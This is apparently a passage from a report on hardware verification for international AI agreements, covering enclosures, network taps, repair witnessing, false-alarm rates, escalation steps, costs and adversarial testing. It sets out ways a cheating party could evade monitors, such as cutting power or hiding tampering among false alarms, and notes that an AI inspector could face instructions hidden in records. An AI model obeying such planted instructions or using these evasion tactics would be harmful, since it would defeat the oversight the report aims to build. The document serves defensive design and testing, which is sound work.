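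At installation, the prover's technicians could handle the cables while the verifier's staff trace every fibre and attach the seals. To test a radio enclosure, an inspector can switch on a jammer inside it and measure how much signal leaks out. Cankaya wants the taps' cables to be monitored continuously after installation, along with everyone who enters the building, including which devices they touch.

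The prover controls the electricity, so it could cut the power to the hash processor and send traffic that nobody records. Wiring the processor and the active warden to the same supply would help, because cutting the power would then stop the traffic too. A battery could keep the tamper sensors running, but Immler, Obermaier and colleagues note that the drawbacks of battery-backed enclosures often discourage their use.

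The hash processor has fixed circuits, so an update would mean replacing it and repeating the earlier steps. If a device's software can be changed, a rival could suspect that a second, secret version exists. A signature proves that a party approved one version, but Petrie and Aarne point out that it is much harder to prove that the party did not approve another. That would probably require evidence from every device that holds the party's signing key.

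When the processor is retired, the verifier should cancel its key before anyone moves it. The two sides could then destroy the memory together and send the rest of the device to a laboratory. Retired devices would be a cheap source of samples for destructive inspection, which could reveal tampering from their years of service.

### Opening the box for repairs

AI hardware breaks often enough to make repairs a routine problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. At that rate, about 9% of GPUs would have such a fault each year, and a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 faults a day.

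Some of these faults probably need only a restart. But if each accelerator had its own enclosure and every fault required a repair by hand, the two sides would have to open 25 enclosures a day. If each repair took two hours and needed two witnesses, witnessing would take 100 person-hours a day, or about 13 people working full shifts every day of the week.

Repairing everything in one weekly session would make the work easier to supervise, because all the openings would happen at a known time in front of both sides. On average, about 90 accelerators, or 0.09% of the site, would be waiting for repair. If each fault also took the other seven accelerators in a server out of use, the loss would be about 0.7%. Either loss is small compared with the benefit to supervision.

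The verifier could instead witness a random tenth of the repairs and monitor the rest with cameras. A prover who needed 30 fake repairs would have only a 4% chance of avoiding a witness every time, but one who needed three would have a 73% chance. The verifier could also test the parts that technicians remove. If many of the supposedly broken accelerators worked, it would have reason to investigate, although a part with an intermittent fault can also pass a test.

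Nobody has published a maintenance procedure of this kind for AI servers. Petrie and Aarne want any enclosure project to begin by finding out how often data centres need to open their hardware and how much less often they could open it.

### Ten alarms a day

Enclosures also produce false alarms. Suppose a site has 100,000 enclosures and each gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. That rate would be excellent for a single device, but the site would have ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year.

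Now suppose the prover breaks into 100 enclosures during the year and sets off 50 alarms. The yearly total would vary by about 60 through chance alone, so 50 extra alarms would not stand out. The verifier would have to investigate the alarms to tell which ones came from break-ins.

How well this works depends on how many innocent alarms the investigators can explain. If they find a clear cause for 95% of them, about 180 a year will remain unexplained, and that number will normally vary by about 14, so another 50 from real break-ins would stand out. If they can explain only half, more than 1,800 will remain, and the 50 break-ins could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

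A careful cheat could wait to tamper until a heatwave or a faulty batch of sensors set off hundreds of alarms at once. It could also run the building hot during the trial period, so that the verifier accepts a high rate of false alarms as normal. The two sides could guard against this by measuring the rate in a laboratory before installation and comparing rates at similar sites in both countries.

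Honest work can cause alarms too. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a test on two servers with two A100 accelerators each. A limit of 1 megabyte per second between the servers separated training from answering customers' requests, because training averaged at least 1,000 times that rate. But loading a model onto the chips broke the limit, and image generation reached about 70% of it. An agreement could make an exception for loading models, but a cheater could then try to disguise other traffic as model loading.

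The prover also has reason to worry about alarms, because a hostile verifier could design a sensor to go off whenever it wanted its inspectors to see a particular rack. The first response to an alarm should therefore give the verifier as little access as possible.

### From an alarm to an accusation

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to determine reliably whether error or malice caused the event. Cankaya warns against acting on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the mistaken confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In the draft, Cankaya asks experts to help design the procedure.

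A simple version could have four levels:

1. Software compares the alarm with temperature, power and maintenance records.
2. Staff from both sides review the camera footage and examine the seal from outside.
3. They open the enclosure together and replace the device.
4. A laboratory takes the device apart, while inspectors check a larger random sample at the site.

If each of the first three levels resolved 90% of the cases it received, the 3,650 false alarms would lead to a manageable workload of 365 staff reviews, about 37 joint openings and about four laboratory examinations a year. The first level might dismiss a real break-in, so the two sides should also send a random share of the dismissed alarms to the next level.

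AI could help with the first level. Cankaya, Hausenloy and Li report building an AI inspector that reads records of chips' power use, memory use and temperature, then gives a verdict, its confidence and the signals behind it. They used it to tell training from inference, not to explain alarms. An inspector like this would also have to resist instructions that a cheater had hidden in the records.

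The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for the later levels. A state can ask another to clarify a suspicious matter, and the other must answer within ten days. A state can also request a challenge inspection, which the treaty's Executive Council can stop only with a three-quarters majority. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

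No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This suggests that states are reluctant to make formal accusations, so an AI agreement should settle most alarms at the technical levels. Some cases will probably remain unexplained even after a laboratory examination. The two sides could agree on how many such cases a site may have each year before the matter goes to their governments.

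### What the estimates include

The published estimates measure different things, so their totals can't be compared directly.

| Equipment | Cost | Time | What the cost covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks with existing chip features | Under $1 million, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year | Similar software is already in use | A firmware update and servers for timing | Judgement |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years | 1–3 years | Adapting existing methods, not making the enclosures | Judgement |
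| Built-in monitor (FlexHEG) | $10–100 million | 2–4 years as a retrofit, 3.7–7.9 years inside new chips | Research and development | Judgement |
| Frontend taps | $885,000 for 200,000 accelerators | A few months for a demonstration gateway | Parts only | Parts list and assumed traffic |
| Taps on internal networks | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost | At least a year before manufacture for copper links | Tap hardware | Parts estimates with open questions about optics |
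| Side-channel defences | $35,000–150,000 per eight racks | No figure | Parts only | Rough parts list from a three-week study |

The FlexHEG figure comes from Petrie and Aarne, who divide the work into four projects totalling roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and possibly more. The largest uncertainty is the design of a trustworthy processor, at 10 to 40 person-years. If a person-year costs $300,000, labour would cost about $15 million to $27 million, leaving much of the figure's upper range for equipment, chip production and setbacks.

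Petrie and Aarne's longest schedule is 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin active work. It allows up to four years to change all the leading chip designs and up to 3.9 more for the new chips to replace the old ones. When they published these estimates in April 2025, they wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks unachievable, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described FlexHEG as a proposal a year later.

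Cankaya's tap estimate is more concrete: about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. But these parts are a small share of what a working system would cost. At the storage price in the gateway paper, storing the answers from a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost about €45 million for each year of records, without compression.

Guards would add about $15 million a year if the site had 20 posts staffed day and night, which would take about 100 people at $150,000 each. Over five years, the storage and guards would cost at least five times as much as the frontend taps and side-channel defences. Together, all these measures would cost roughly 4% of the price of a $9.3 billion site, which is below Cankaya's 10% ceiling but well above the 1% ideal. This excludes the evaluation facility, destructive inspections and any lost computing time.

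### Who is building and paying

Amodo Design has the widest range of published hardware work. It has built prototypes of a network tap and a bandwidth limiter, and has tested memory wipes on H200 accelerators. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes its approach to a hashing device that sits behind a tap. The engineers first had to define what the device should hash, which could be anything from whole packets to only the data inside them. Amodo is also investigating whether optical splitters leave enough light at AI network speeds. Cankaya reports that the company is expanding its engineering team.

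Another group, Ulyssean, built a tap prototype in 2025, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. TamperSec is developing enclosures, and jonathan h advertised jobs there for two kinds of engineer and a head of business development. TamperSec does not appear to have published any test results.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a demonstration device for its gateway design would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a relatively small sum for parts.

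The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, commissioned the FlexHEG studies. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites grant proposals for, among other things, a comprehensive prototype of ping-based location checks, which would mainly help with export controls.

These demonstrations cover separate parts. A pilot that joined a tap, a hashing device and a small evaluation facility would test whether these parts work together. Cankaya suggests starting with inference only and thinks off-the-shelf components would be enough for a small pilot.

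### Testing against an attacker who has practised

A state can build copies of the monitoring equipment and rehearse in secret, so a test programme should also give its testers the full design, several copies, a good laboratory and plenty of time. Cankaya proposes testing whether the testers can run undeclared work on monitored hardware at a significant scale and get the results out.

To be 95% confident that an attack escapes detection at least 99% of the time, an attacker would need to rehearse it on copies of the device about 300 times in a row without being detected. Even then, the result would apply to the real device only if that device behaved like the copies. Secret sensor settings, surprise inspections and random differences between enclosures make rehearsals less informative.

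If inspectors catch all 30 break-ins in a trial, the true rate of missed break-ins could still be as high as 9.5%. If they catch all 300 in a larger trial, the limit falls to 1%. Each method of attack needs its own calculation, because a real attacker would choose the method inspectors miss most often. The trials should also include untouched devices and honestly repaired ones, and the inspectors should not know which are which.

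A prover who finds a way to fool the verifier's device has little reason to reveal it. During testing, the verifier's own team should therefore try to evade detection while the prover's team tries to extract secrets, so that each team looks for weaknesses that threaten its own side. Independent testers could earn prizes for finding anything both teams missed. Petrie and Aarne add that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge the strongest enclosures, although they may not want to share what they know.

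Certification would put the test results in a form that negotiators could write into an agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) analyses existing security standards as groundwork for minimum requirements for verifiable data centres. Some existing rules would be useful. For example, according to MIRI, the AI security standard SL5 requires X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of components.

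Other standards would be hard for a rival to accept. Manufacturers test some power filters against specifications that the US National Security Agency keeps classified, so China could not check what passing meant. A shared scheme would need public tests that laboratories in both countries could repeat. It would also have to cover installation and repair, because a device certificate such as FIPS 140-3 does not show that anyone connected the right cables or supervised the last repair.

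The certificate should state the measured detection rate for each kind of attack and expire after a fixed time. Laboratories would keep testing units taken at random from the production line and working sites. If a laboratory found a new attack, the two sides might have to replace 100,000 devices. The agreement should therefore specify interim measures, such as extra guards and more frequent inspections.
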